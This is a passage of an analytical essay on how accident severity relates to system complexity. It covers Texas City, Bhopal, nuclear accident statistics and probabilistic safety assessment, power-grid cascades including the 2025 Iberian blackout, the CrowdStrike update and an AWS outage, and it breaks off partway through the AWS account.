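All the deaths at Texas City occurred in or near temporary office trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum. BP had put the trailers there for maintenance work on other units. Both BP and the safety board acknowledged that the trailers' location greatly increased the number of deaths and injuries, according to EHS Today's *BP*. BP's investigation also concluded that workers who knew of the trouble could have prevented many injuries by telling people nearby to leave.

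The same mistakes and the same release would probably have killed far fewer people, perhaps none, if the trailers had been a long way off. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) reports that the explosion heavily damaged a trailer 600 feet away.

Losses also varied enormously within the same refinery. Two further serious accidents followed within five months, causing reported property damage of $30 million and $2 million. The $1.5 billion figure for the March accident may cover more than property, so the three figures are not strictly comparable, but the refinery's complexity did not change enough between March and August to explain such different losses.

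Bhopal killed at least 250 times as many people as Texas City, although the refinery was almost certainly the more complex of the two plants. Neglect played a large part in both accidents, and the death tolls differed mainly because of what escaped. A blast weakens quickly with distance. The Texas City explosion damaged houses up to three-quarters of a mile away but killed nobody outside the refinery, and officials there told 43,000 people to stay indoors. In Bhopal, a toxic gas drifted into homes, where people had no warning and did not know what it was.

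The two accidents show that the events that start an accident may explain very little about its severity. An investigator who looks only at why the water got into the tank or why the tower overflowed will not learn why one accident killed thousands and the other 15. Two accidents are too few, however, to show that complexity never affects severity.

Loosening coupling, as Perrow recommends, can conflict with reducing hazard. A tank of methyl isocyanate gives a pesticide plant slack, because the plant can keep running when the unit that makes the chemical stops, but it also puts a large amount of poison in one place. A plant that used the chemical as fast as it made it would be more tightly coupled and might stop more often, but it would have much less to release in an accident.

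Other measures limit the harm without changing the process. In the 19th century, DuPont's gunpowder works on the Brandywine river in Delaware had frequent explosions. Perrow describes how the company made the walls facing the river flimsy, so that a blast would go out over the water rather than into the neighbouring sheds.

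## Nuclear power

Most reactors also have a containment building, a thick shell of steel and concrete that limits the harm once an accident has begun. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which gave Perrow his theory, about half of the reactor's core melted, but the containment building held. Very little radioactive material reached anyone, and there are no confirmed deaths.

### Three Mile Island

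The plant's second reactor had been in commercial service for three months when the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped, at about 4 a.m. on 28 March. The reactor shut down within seconds. It was still dangerous, because the fuel keeps producing heat for days after a shutdown, and water has to carry this "decay heat" away. Four small problems then combined:

1. Backup pumps started automatically, but workers had left two valves closed after maintenance, so no water reached the steam generators for about eight minutes.
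2. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as designed. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.
3. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the signal to close had gone out.
4. The water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, read high because steam elsewhere in the system was pushing water into it. The operators had no gauge for the water in the reactor itself. They concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

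The relief valve stayed open for about two hours and 20 minutes, until a newly arrived colleague suggested closing a second valve in the same pipe.

Comparing the Three Mile Island accident with an earlier failure at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, provides good evidence that slow diagnosis can increase the harm. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was undamaged. The comparison isn't exact, because Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent of full power and had less decay heat to remove.

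Davis-Besse is also a problem for Perrow's argument because the same interaction had already happened there, so someone could have foreseen it, although the operators at Three Mile Island had not heard about it. According to *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), every major nuclear accident had such a precursor.

The Three Mile Island accident did almost no harm to health but was very expensive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, roughly a sixth of a chest X-ray. The clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Wheatley and colleagues put the total loss at $2.8 billion in a 2015 preprint. *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) gives their revised figure of $11 billion.

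### Counting the losses

For the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues searched English-language archives, press reports, regulatory filings and research papers for accidents that killed at least one person or caused at least $50,000 in property damage. They covered reactors and other parts of the fuel cycle, such as mines, fuel factories and transport, and compiled 174 events with an estimated cost.

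Their analysis uses only events that cost at least $20 million in 2013 dollars, because smaller ones often go unreported. *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents* (Hofert and Wüthrich, 2013) had applied a $20 million threshold to an earlier version of the data, leaving 61 losses. The events below it include a maintenance worker falling through an unmarked manhole and shutdowns over earthquake concerns. More than half of these smaller losses were in the United States, which suggests that Americans reported them more readily.

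According to the preprint, the rate of accidents above the threshold declined from the 1970s onward, dropped again after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year. With 388 reactors in operation, that is about one accident a year worldwide.

Severity also changed, with the median cost falling from $283 million for the 44 accidents before 1980 to $77 million for the 59 after. Before 1980, the probability of a loss fell quickly as its size increased. The heavy tail, with its exponent of about 0.55, appears only in the later losses.

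Some of these numbers changed before the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2017. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, summarise the revised work and say that the preprint had used a different dataset and methodology. The main differences are:

| | 2015 preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the database | 174 | 216 |
| Events above $20 million | 103 | 104 |
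| Cost of Chernobyl | $32 billion | $259 billion |
| Cost of Fukushima | $166 billion | $166 billion |
| Cost of Three Mile Island | $2.8 billion | $11 billion |
| Tail exponent | about 0.55 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Time for a 50% chance of a loss as large as Fukushima's | 50 years | 60–150 years |
| Time for a 50% chance of a loss as large as Three Mile Island's | 10 years | 10–20 years |

The estimated cost of Chernobyl rose eightfold between versions of the data, which reduced Fukushima's share of all the damage from close to 60 percent to about a third. The figure for Fukushima had also changed a great deal before then, since Hofert and Wüthrich had used a first estimate of $28 billion. An error of this size in one ordinary accident would hardly matter, but Chernobyl and Fukushima together make up 84 percent of the damage in the revised data. The tail exponent barely changed, because it depends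 on all the losses above the threshold, not just the largest two.

The exponent makes it possible to estimate how often a loss of a given size will recur. For a loss above $10 billion, which is 500 times the threshold, the Pareto formula gives:

P(X > $10 billion) = (10,000/20)^(-0.55) = 500^(-0.55) ≈ 0.033

About one in 30 accidents above the threshold should cost more than $10 billion. If one accident a year exceeds the threshold, a loss of that size would occur about every 30 years on average. The interval is 22 years with an exponent of 0.5 and 42 years with an exponent of 0.6, the two ends of the published range.

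The preprint's record from 1980 to 2014 contains three losses of this size, while the formula predicts about two among 59 accidents. That is a reasonable fit, but three events are too few to confirm the formula. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) gives a standard error of about 50 percent for its own forecasts of the largest accidents.

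### Did safety measures leave the largest accidents?

In the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents while extreme ones became more frequent. The 2016 summary goes further and says that past reforms have apparently produced accidents with major costs. If that is right, nuclear power provides the missing evidence that safeguards make the remaining accidents worse.

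However, the preprint's own list of the 15 most expensive events, each costing at least $1.3 billion, shows that such accidents became rarer after 1980. Eleven happened before 1980 and only four afterwards, although total reactor operating time was several times greater in the later period. Their share of the accidents above the threshold also fell, from a quarter before 1980 to about 7 percent afterwards.

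The increase appears only among the most expensive accidents. Three accidents after 1980 each cost more than $10 billion, compared with none before 1980, or one if the revised figure for Three Mile Island is right. Reactors accumulated much more operating time after 1980, so three against one is no evidence that such accidents became more frequent per reactor-year.

Eight of the 11 expensive accidents before 1980 happened at Sellafield, Rocky Flats, Kyshtym and Idaho Falls, sites that did weapons, reprocessing or research work. The four later ones happened at power stations or a prototype power reactor. Some of the change in severity between the two periods may therefore come from comparing different kinds of facilities.

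Better reporting could explain much of the fall in the median. According to Hofert and Wüthrich, the number of events reported in the United States was rather high after Three Mile Island, perhaps as an overreaction to the accident. If the record were missing 30 cheaper accidents from before 1980, the true median would be roughly the seventh-cheapest accident on the list instead of the 22nd. Wheatley and colleagues accept that both safety and reporting probably changed. Better reporting does not explain the heavier tail, though, because recording more small accidents makes large ones a smaller share of the total, which should make the tail look lighter.

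The dependence on English-language sources has the opposite effect, making the largest accidents look more typical than they are. The preprint lists 31 accidents in North America from 1980 to 2014 and 12 in Western Europe, even though Western Europe had more reactor-years, so North America's rate per reactor-year is almost three times as high. American plants may have been worse, but it is at least as likely that the search missed European accidents. An accident as large as Chernobyl was certain to be found, but a $30 million repair at a Soviet plant might never have reached an English-language newspaper.

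Wheatley and Sornette later helped build a replacement for these data. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, describe about 900 events, more than 90 percent of them with official sources. They call the new database considerably larger and of much higher quality than the earlier cost database. Even in the new database, North America has 55 percent of the power-plant events relevant to core safety but only 29 percent of the reactor-years.

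Cost is a doubtful measure of how bad an accident was. The third most expensive event in both versions, at $15.5 billion, was a 1995 sodium coolant leak at the Monju prototype reactor in Tsuruga, Japan. The leak injured nobody and released no radioactive material outside the plant, but the operator hid video footage of the damage, and the reactor stayed shut for more than 14 years. Wheatley and colleagues say that mismanagement, concealment and ever-stricter regulation make many events that are minor for safety very costly. Without Monju, the later period has only two accidents above $10 billion.

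The statistical evidence for a change around 1980 is also weaker than it looks. A test gave a 1.5 percent probability that losses before and after that date would differ this much if their distribution had stayed the same. But the researchers chose 1980 partly because the plotted losses seemed to change there, and choosing a date this way makes a chance difference look more significant. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, on which Sornette also worked, compared 99 events across three periods and found no significant change in the distribution of losses. It concluded that the industry had become better at preventing incidents but no better at stopping them from growing.

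The preprint also argues that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", events too large to belong to the same distribution as the rest. Its evidence comes mainly from a logarithmic scale of radiation releases, on which Chernobyl, Fukushima, Kyshtym and Three Mile Island form a cluster far above the other accidents. The preprint suggests that beyond some point an accident runs out of control.

Three Mile Island is hard to accept as one of the four outliers. It scores 7.9 on this scale and Chernobyl 8.0, which implies that it released almost 80 percent as much radioactivity as Chernobyl. Yet the 2012 study leaves it out of its count of large releases because so little escaped. The sample also has only 15 accidents, including the four outliers. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, warn that tests for outliers are highly sensitive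 to the distribution assumed for the other events.

The record supports the claim that nuclear accidents became less frequent, and probably that medium-sized ones did too. The largest possible accident could still happen, but there is no good evidence that safety measures made it larger or more likely.

### Probabilistic safety assessment

Because meltdowns are rare, engineers estimate their probability with probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which starts from the failure rates of parts. They list initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and draw an event tree that branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. They then use fault trees to trace the failure of each safeguard to particular pumps, valves, switches and human errors.

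Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in ten years on average. All its backup generators fail to start in one such case out of 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten. The probability of a meltdown from this sequence is:

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year

That is once in 100,000 reactor-years. The engineers repeat the calculation for every sequence they can think of and add up the results.

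A full probabilistic safety assessment of a nuclear plant is very large. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation. Wheatley and colleagues say that only highly specialised experts can attempt to understand such models fully. Assessments have three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core would be damaged, level 2 how much radioactive material would escape, and level 3 how the release would affect people and the environment. Most countries require the first two levels, but level 3 assessments are rare.

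*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* gives typical safety-analysis results of one core-damage accident in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, with large releases about ten times rarer. Reactors had run for up to 15,000 reactor-years by the time of the study, so 1.5 core-damage accidents would be expected at the higher frequency and 0.15 at the lower. There had been three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, counting Fukushima's three melted reactors as one accident.

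How surprising the accident record is depends on the assumed frequency. If 1.5 accidents were expected, the chance of three or more is 19 percent, so the record does not contradict the assessment. If 0.15 were expected, the chance is about one in 2,000. For large releases, the most pessimistic of the typical values also gives an expected 0.15 accidents. Two happened, which has a probability of about 1 percent at that rate.

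The gap between assessed and historical risk is far wider for financial losses. Hofert and Wüthrich cite an assessment of the Mühleberg plant in Switzerland that puts the annual probability of a loss above $10 billion at one in ten million. If all 388 reactors were like Mühleberg, the world would have such a loss about once in 26,000 years, compared with once in 30 years under the Pareto fit to historical losses. The comparison is crude because one Swiss plant cannot represent all the others and the historical losses come from many kinds of nuclear site. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 800 times.

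According to the 2012 study, risk assessments usually treat one reactor at a time, assume a good safety culture, consider only unintentional failures, and leave out cascading failures. They also treat the plant as almost isolated from its surroundings and ignore other sources of radiation, such as spent fuel pools. Several of these assumptions failed at once at Fukushima because the same tsunami struck a row of reactors.

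According to Wheatley and colleagues, specialists in the method reply that there is nothing wrong with it in general, but that many assessments cover only normal operation or causes inside the plant, and outsiders wrongly read the results as the total risk. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that an assessment that leaves out floods does not give the probability of a meltdown, though it may still help in comparing two pump designs.

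A wider scope would not completely solve the problem, because nobody can prove that a list of accident sequences is complete. The regulator's models had failed to capture 30 percent of the significant near-accidents at US plants between 2000 and 2010. This supports Downer's doubt that anyone can know the probability of a meltdown precisely.

Analysts can also check the calculations against near-accidents, which gives them hundreds of events to use instead of three. They estimate the probability that each near-accident would have gone on to damage the core, then add up these probabilities. If 50 near-accidents in 1,000 reactor-years each had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a meltdown, the expected number of meltdowns would be 0.05, or one in 20,000 reactor-years.

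Wheatley and colleagues applied this method to US plants and found that the risk of core damage had fallen about a hundredfold since Three Mile Island. The regulator's estimate for 1969–1979 was one accident in roughly 430 reactor-years. The recent risk appears to be below one in 10,000 reactor-years, which agrees with the plants' assessments. An average over the whole history of nuclear power therefore probably overstates how often a modern American plant will have a meltdown.

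This check is not fully independent, because the probabilities for individual near-accidents come from PSA models, and it may miss very rare accidents. One of the researchers also works for the Leibstadt plant. Still, Wheatley and Sornette, who had warned in 2016 that the industry's methods predict accidents poorly, were now fairly confident in its figures for core damage.

Some of the improvement came from making plants more complex. The Beznau plant in Switzerland spent half a billion dollars on extra safety systems in protected bunkers, and its estimated risk of core damage fell sharply. As in aviation, the added complexity seems to have made failures rarer, but that doesn't mean a meltdown at Beznau would now cost less.

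### Causes outside the plant

A plant's own faults may account for only a small part of the remaining risk. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) attribute 95 percent of the risk to causes outside the plant, based on a large database of near-accidents and their own generic probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) models.

In a 2018 database, Wheatley and colleagues trace only 13 percent of the events relevant to core safety to external triggers, which include natural hazards and the loss of outside power. However, an earthquake or a flood can disable several safeguards at once, while a broken pump usually leaves the others working. Spare equipment on the same site offers little protection against such common-cause failures.

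At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami then flooded the backup generators. Without cooling, three reactors melted down. The same tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about ten kilometres to the south. One of Daini's outside power lines survived, so the operators could still monitor and control the reactors, and they avoided any core damage. The two plants had the same owner and broadly similar technology, so complexity can't explain why the tsunami led to a $166 billion loss at one and a near-accident at the other.

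The 95 percent figure needs some caution because it depends on models as well as experience. Two of the three major accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, began inside the plant. The figure may still be right for today's reactors if operators have removed many of the internal weaknesses. In that case, interactions like those Perrow described at Three Mile Island would add little to the present risk unless something outside the plant set them off.

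Sornette and Ayoub calculate that new designs focused on external causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide. Wheatley and colleagues forecast a 50 percent chance of such an accident within 60 to 150 years, which corresponds to an average of one every 87 to 216 years or so. The new designs would therefore reduce the frequency by a factor of 1.4 to 3.5, which is useful but far from eliminating the danger.

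### Deaths and money

The three major accidents released very different amounts of radioactive material. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the power of the fourth reactor surged during a safety test on 26 April 1986. Explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no Western-style containment building, and a fire carried radioactive material into the air for about ten days. The accident cost $259 billion, almost 24 times as much as Three Mile Island. The Soviet reactor was probably no more complex than the one at Three Mile Island, but its design was less stable, and much less stood between its fuel and the open air.

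Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within a few months. The number of later deaths is disputed. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, estimated that up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. A 2006 report commissioned by a Green member of the European Parliament estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths by including small doses across a much larger population.

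The larger estimates assume that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. If 500 million people each receive a dose that adds a one-in-100,000 chance of fatal cancer, the calculation gives 5,000 deaths. These deaths may be real, but no study could detect them among the roughly 100 million people in that population who would die of cancer anyway, so the estimate of their number depends on the assumption.

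At Fukushima, radiation killed nobody in the short term. The Japanese government has attributed one later death from lung cancer to it, and Wheatley and colleagues say that researchers expect hundreds of future cancer deaths. The evacuation has killed far more people. Wheatley and colleagues cite at least 573 deaths from it, and officials in Fukushima Prefecture have since counted more than 2,300 deaths related to the aftermath, although some of these people were fleeing damage from the earthquake and tsunami. The accident caused the evacuation deaths indirectly. A smaller evacuation might have killed fewer people, but it would have left more people exposed to radiation.

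Deaths account for little of the financial loss from nuclear accidents. Valued at $6 million each, the 573 evacuation deaths at Fukushima come to $3.4 billion, or 2 percent of the accident's cost. Even 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl would come to $24 billion, about 9 percent of its cost. Nuclear accidents top a ranking by cost largely because of contaminated land, abandoned homes, clean-up and lost electricity. A ranking by deaths would look different, since Bhopal killed at least as many people as the Chernobyl Forum expects Chernobyl to kill, and most of Bhopal's victims died within days.

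Our World in Data, a research publication based at Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is about a tenth of what a large reactor generates in a year. Its estimate for nuclear power is 0.03, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. The nuclear figure uses a low death toll for Chernobyl. But reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours in total, so another 60,000 deaths would add 0.6 per terawatt-hour, and coal would still be about 40 times as deadly.

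Nuclear power kills far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity, although its worst accidents are far more severe than any a coal-fired power station can have. Most deaths from coal are caused by air pollution that power stations produce in normal operation. Comparing the two by the severity of a single failure would leave out these deaths and make coal appear safer.

Nuclear power also does fairly well on the average cost of accidents. Wheatley and colleagues assume one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and an average cost of $100 billion per accident, which gives $10 million per reactor-year. For a reactor that generates ten terawatt-hours a year, that is about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than their figure for the external costs of fossil fuels.

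This sounds much more reassuring than the warnings of 2015 and 2016, but the numbers have hardly changed. At $10 million a year each, 388 reactors come to $3.9 billion a year. The preprint had estimated an average of $1.5 billion a year if no accident could be worse than Fukushima, and about $5.4 billion if one could be ten times worse. Such sums look alarming when compared with the price of a new power station, as they were in the preprint, but small when divided among all the electricity that reactors generate.

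An average of this kind is useful to a government choosing between energy sources for the next 50 years, but much less useful to a country where an accident happens, which may have to pay $100 billion or more within a few years. Taxpayers usually bear much of that cost, partly because laws such as the US Price-Anderson Act limit what operators must pay.

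## Power grids and shared software

One failure in a power grid or a software update can disrupt millions of people within minutes, because they all depend on the same connected system. This can happen even though a grid stores almost no energy, since power stations must generate electricity as people use it, and a software update contains nothing toxic. The worst nuclear accidents, by contrast, are expensive mainly because of the radioactive material that escapes.

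### How a grid failure spreads

Electricity flows along every available path, so when one line fails, its power shifts to the others at once. Suppose four identical lines carry 300 megawatts (MW) each to a city. If one fails, the other three must carry 400 MW each. Lines with a limit of 450 MW can carry this load. If the limit is 350 MW, the lines overheat, protective equipment disconnects another one, and the last two would have to carry 600 MW each. The two grids are equally complex, but the second collapses because its lines have too little spare capacity.

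When a grid loses a generator, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Automatic systems then disconnect some customers, a step called load shedding, to bring demand back into line with supply.

Failures can also spread through rising voltage. High-voltage lines that carry little power push the voltage up. Power stations and shunt reactors (coils connected to the grid) hold it down by absorbing reactive power. If the voltage still rises too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage. They then stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

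### The sizes of blackouts

Most blackouts are small, but a few are enormous. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) found that the sizes of North American blackouts over 15 years had a heavy tail. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) gives fitted power-law exponents of 1.3 to 2.0 for North American blackouts between 1984 and 1998, and about 1.6 for New Zealand and Sweden, 1.7 for Norway and 1.8 for China.

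These exponents describe how likely blackouts of about a given size are. The exponent a in the Pareto formula describes how likely a loss is to exceed a given size, and is one less. The North American range therefore corresponds to values of a between 0.3 and 1.0, which includes the 0.55 estimated for nuclear losses. When a = 0.3, a blackout is only about half as likely to exceed a size ten times larger.

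The true tail is probably less extreme. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) reports that simple fits to all the data give values of a below 1, but that methods that concentrate on the largest blackouts clearly indicate a finite mean. Even so, *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) found that in the western North American grid, large blackouts pose a greater risk than medium-sized ones, and that the average blackout size varies widely from year to year.

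Researchers disagree about what causes the heavy tail of blackout sizes. Carreras and his co-authors favoured self-organised criticality, in which a system drifts by itself into a state where a small disturbance can have effects of any size. In a grid, growing demand would use up spare capacity until a blackout forced the owners to add more. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* argues instead that the heavy tail comes from the sizes of cities. A few cities are far larger than the rest, and the size of a blackout depends largely on the biggest city in the area that loses power.

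If the city explanation is right, the heavy tail is not evidence that complexity makes blackouts worse. Even a simple grid would have a few huge blackouts if it served one huge city and many small towns. The exponent alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict a heavy tail.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* (Pastucha, 2025) reports that it affected 60 million people and that restoring power took between six and 24 hours. All trains and subways stopped, and airlines cancelled most flights.

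The blackout was the first to be caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings of a 49-member panel, reports that the voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. When the grid later started to oscillate, the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that stopped the oscillations. The procedure also reduced the power flowing through some lines, which raised the voltage, though at first it stayed within the permitted range.

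Several defences against high voltage were weak:

- Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage was low during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the capacity was connected.
- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage changed.
- Some conventional power stations did not control voltage as the rules required.
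- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little margin before generators disconnected.

The collapse itself took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants supplying 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
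| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*. Nobody could have diagnosed the fault and responded in the 21 seconds after the first disconnection. Load shedding started automatically, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers helps when generation is too low, but it also reduces the power on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

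People had time to act earlier. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said that early action to control the voltage could have prevented the collapse and that some of the disconnections were apparently improper, according to La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2025). The first occurred when the main grid was at only 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The voltage on the other side of the plants' transformer had triggered its protection. ENTSO-E's panel found that many such protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

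Estimates of the blackout's cost to Spain differ by a factor of more than five. GNA's *Business group says power outage in Spain caused €1.6bn in damages* (2025) reports a business federation's estimate of €1.6 billion, about 0.1 percent of GDP, and some bank analysts' estimates of €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion. The government's preliminary estimate was at most €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025).

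CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* gives the lowest estimate, less than €400 million, based on card payments and cash withdrawals. Household spending fell by 34 percent that day, but people made up more than half of the shortfall over the next two days. The calculation assumes that the blackout did not affect investment, exports or public spending, so it probably leaves out some losses. Insurance Journal (2025) reports damage to industrial ovens and a meat industry estimate of up to €190 million in losses.

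Even €4.5 billion is only about €90 per person in Spain, and is close to the $5.2 billion Maryland expects to pay for one new bridge. The blackout affected an enormous number of people, but most lost little more than a day's business or travel.

Complexity helps explain why the voltage got out of control. ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause and described complex interactions among the companies that use and run the grid. Perrow classed power grids as mostly linear, but a grid with many separately owned plants that affect one another's voltage seems closer to his complex systems. He might still not have called this a system accident, because some owners had broken the rules.

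Links between power grids can increase the number of people affected by a failure, but they can also help restore power sooner. The blackout in Spain and Portugal spread across both countries because their generators shared one synchronised grid. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance after the lines to France disconnected. Links to France and Morocco later helped restore the supply, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, published by ACER, the EU's energy regulator.

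### When more links help

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) used a model to study this trade-off in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*. Real failures do cross from one grid to another. Brummitt and colleagues note that the largest blackout in North American history, in August 2003, spread from Ohio to Michigan and then to Ontario and New York.

In the model, grains of sand represent load and fall at random on the nodes of a network. A node with three connections topples when it holds three grains, sending one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. A few grains disappear as they move, which keeps the network from filling up.

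The researchers simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three connections inside its own network and a probability p of having one link to the other network. They counted a cascade as large if it toppled more than half of the nodes in one network. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the number of links between the networks rose from about two to 150, and the chance of a large cascade in either network fell by about 70 percent. With more links than that, the chance rose again.

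A few links help because the neighbouring network can absorb some of the load. In an isolated network, each toppling causes one more on average, and the branching model then gives an infinite mean cascade size. With p = 0.075, each toppling causes about 0.98 more in the same network and 0.02 in the other. If no load came back, the average cascade would topple only about 53 nodes in the network where it began. Some load comes back, but most of the load that crosses over dies out in the other network because most cascades are small.

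When two networks have too many links between them, cascades spread more easily from one to the other, and more of the load that a network diverts to its neighbour comes back. Each link also lets the nodes at its ends hold more load, so both networks carry more load that can feed a cascade.

This extra load also made the largest cascades across the two networks combined slightly larger. To test whether the links themselves were responsible, the researchers replaced connections inside each network with links between the networks, which left the total capacity unchanged. The largest combined cascades then did not grow significantly. This is close to a fair test, which is hard to run on real technologies. In the model, total load affected the size of the largest cascades more than the number of links between the networks did.

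However, links made small cascades more common. An owner who wanted to prevent small failures would isolate the network, which would make large failures more likely. The researchers compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets fuel build up for a big one.

The model is much simpler than a real grid. Sand does not follow the laws of electric current, and the model has no voltage, so it could not reproduce the Iberian collapse. In simulations on maps of two real grids in the southeastern United States, adding links similarly reduced the largest cascades in one of the grids. The 70 percent figure is not a forecast for any real grid, but the model is a good reason to doubt that more connections must make failures larger.

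### The CrowdStrike update

Shared software can lead to very large common-cause failures. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon sensor, which monitors for attacks. The file was available for only 78 minutes but crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

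CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the company's sensor and a new type of detection rule introduced in February. The rules had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm while the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything. But one of the rules sent on 19 July required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

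Several checks could have caught the mistake. The program that validated the file was wrongly written to expect 21 values from the sensor, and the sensor did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list. The company's tests and first several releases had all used a wildcard in the 21st field, so months of normal operation did not show that the field worked. CrowdStrike blames a "confluence" of these problems, which resembles Perrow's account of accidents, but poor testing explains the fault better than complexity does, since programmers have long known to check the length of a list.

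The damage was so great partly because the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This helps it detect attacks, but an error there can crash the whole computer. Access to other systems is itself a hazard, and some AI agents also have such access.

Only machines that used the same file could fail. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use it and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. More than eight million Windows machines would not have crashed together if the company had released the file in stages. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor this way, starting with its own computers, but it did not do the same for detection rules, which it treated as data.

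If the file had gone to 1 percent of those eight million machines first, about 80,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have withdrawn it before the rest received it. A short trial would probably have been enough because the fault appeared so quickly, unlike a robotaxi fault that appears only in a citywide power cut. Staging makes computers wait longer for protection against new attacks, but a delay of an hour or so seems worthwhile to avoid most of the crashes. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and lets customers choose when to install them.

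CrowdStrike found the problem quickly, but repairs were slow. The sensor's driver loads early when a computer starts, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, eight million repairs would take two million hours, or about a thousand years of full-time work. More than 97 percent of the Windows sensors were back online by 24 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), and about 99 percent by 29 July.

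Insurance analysts estimate that the outage cost large US companies about $5.4 billion. This widely quoted figure is a rough estimate rather than a total of reported losses, and it leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world.

### The Amazon outage

Complexity played a larger part in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. The outage began late on 19 October 2025 in the company's Northern Virginia region and lasted about 14 and a half hours. It disrupted Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, among other services, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025).

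AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database on which many customers and other AWS services depend. Programs find it by looking up its addresses in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. One program regularly wrote a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations for safety, installed the latest list. The failure took four steps:

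1. One copy ran unusually slowly while it was installing an old list.
2. Another copy installed a newer list and then started to delete lists that were long out of date.
3. The slow copy replaced the newer list with its old one. It had checked that its list was current, but only before it started.
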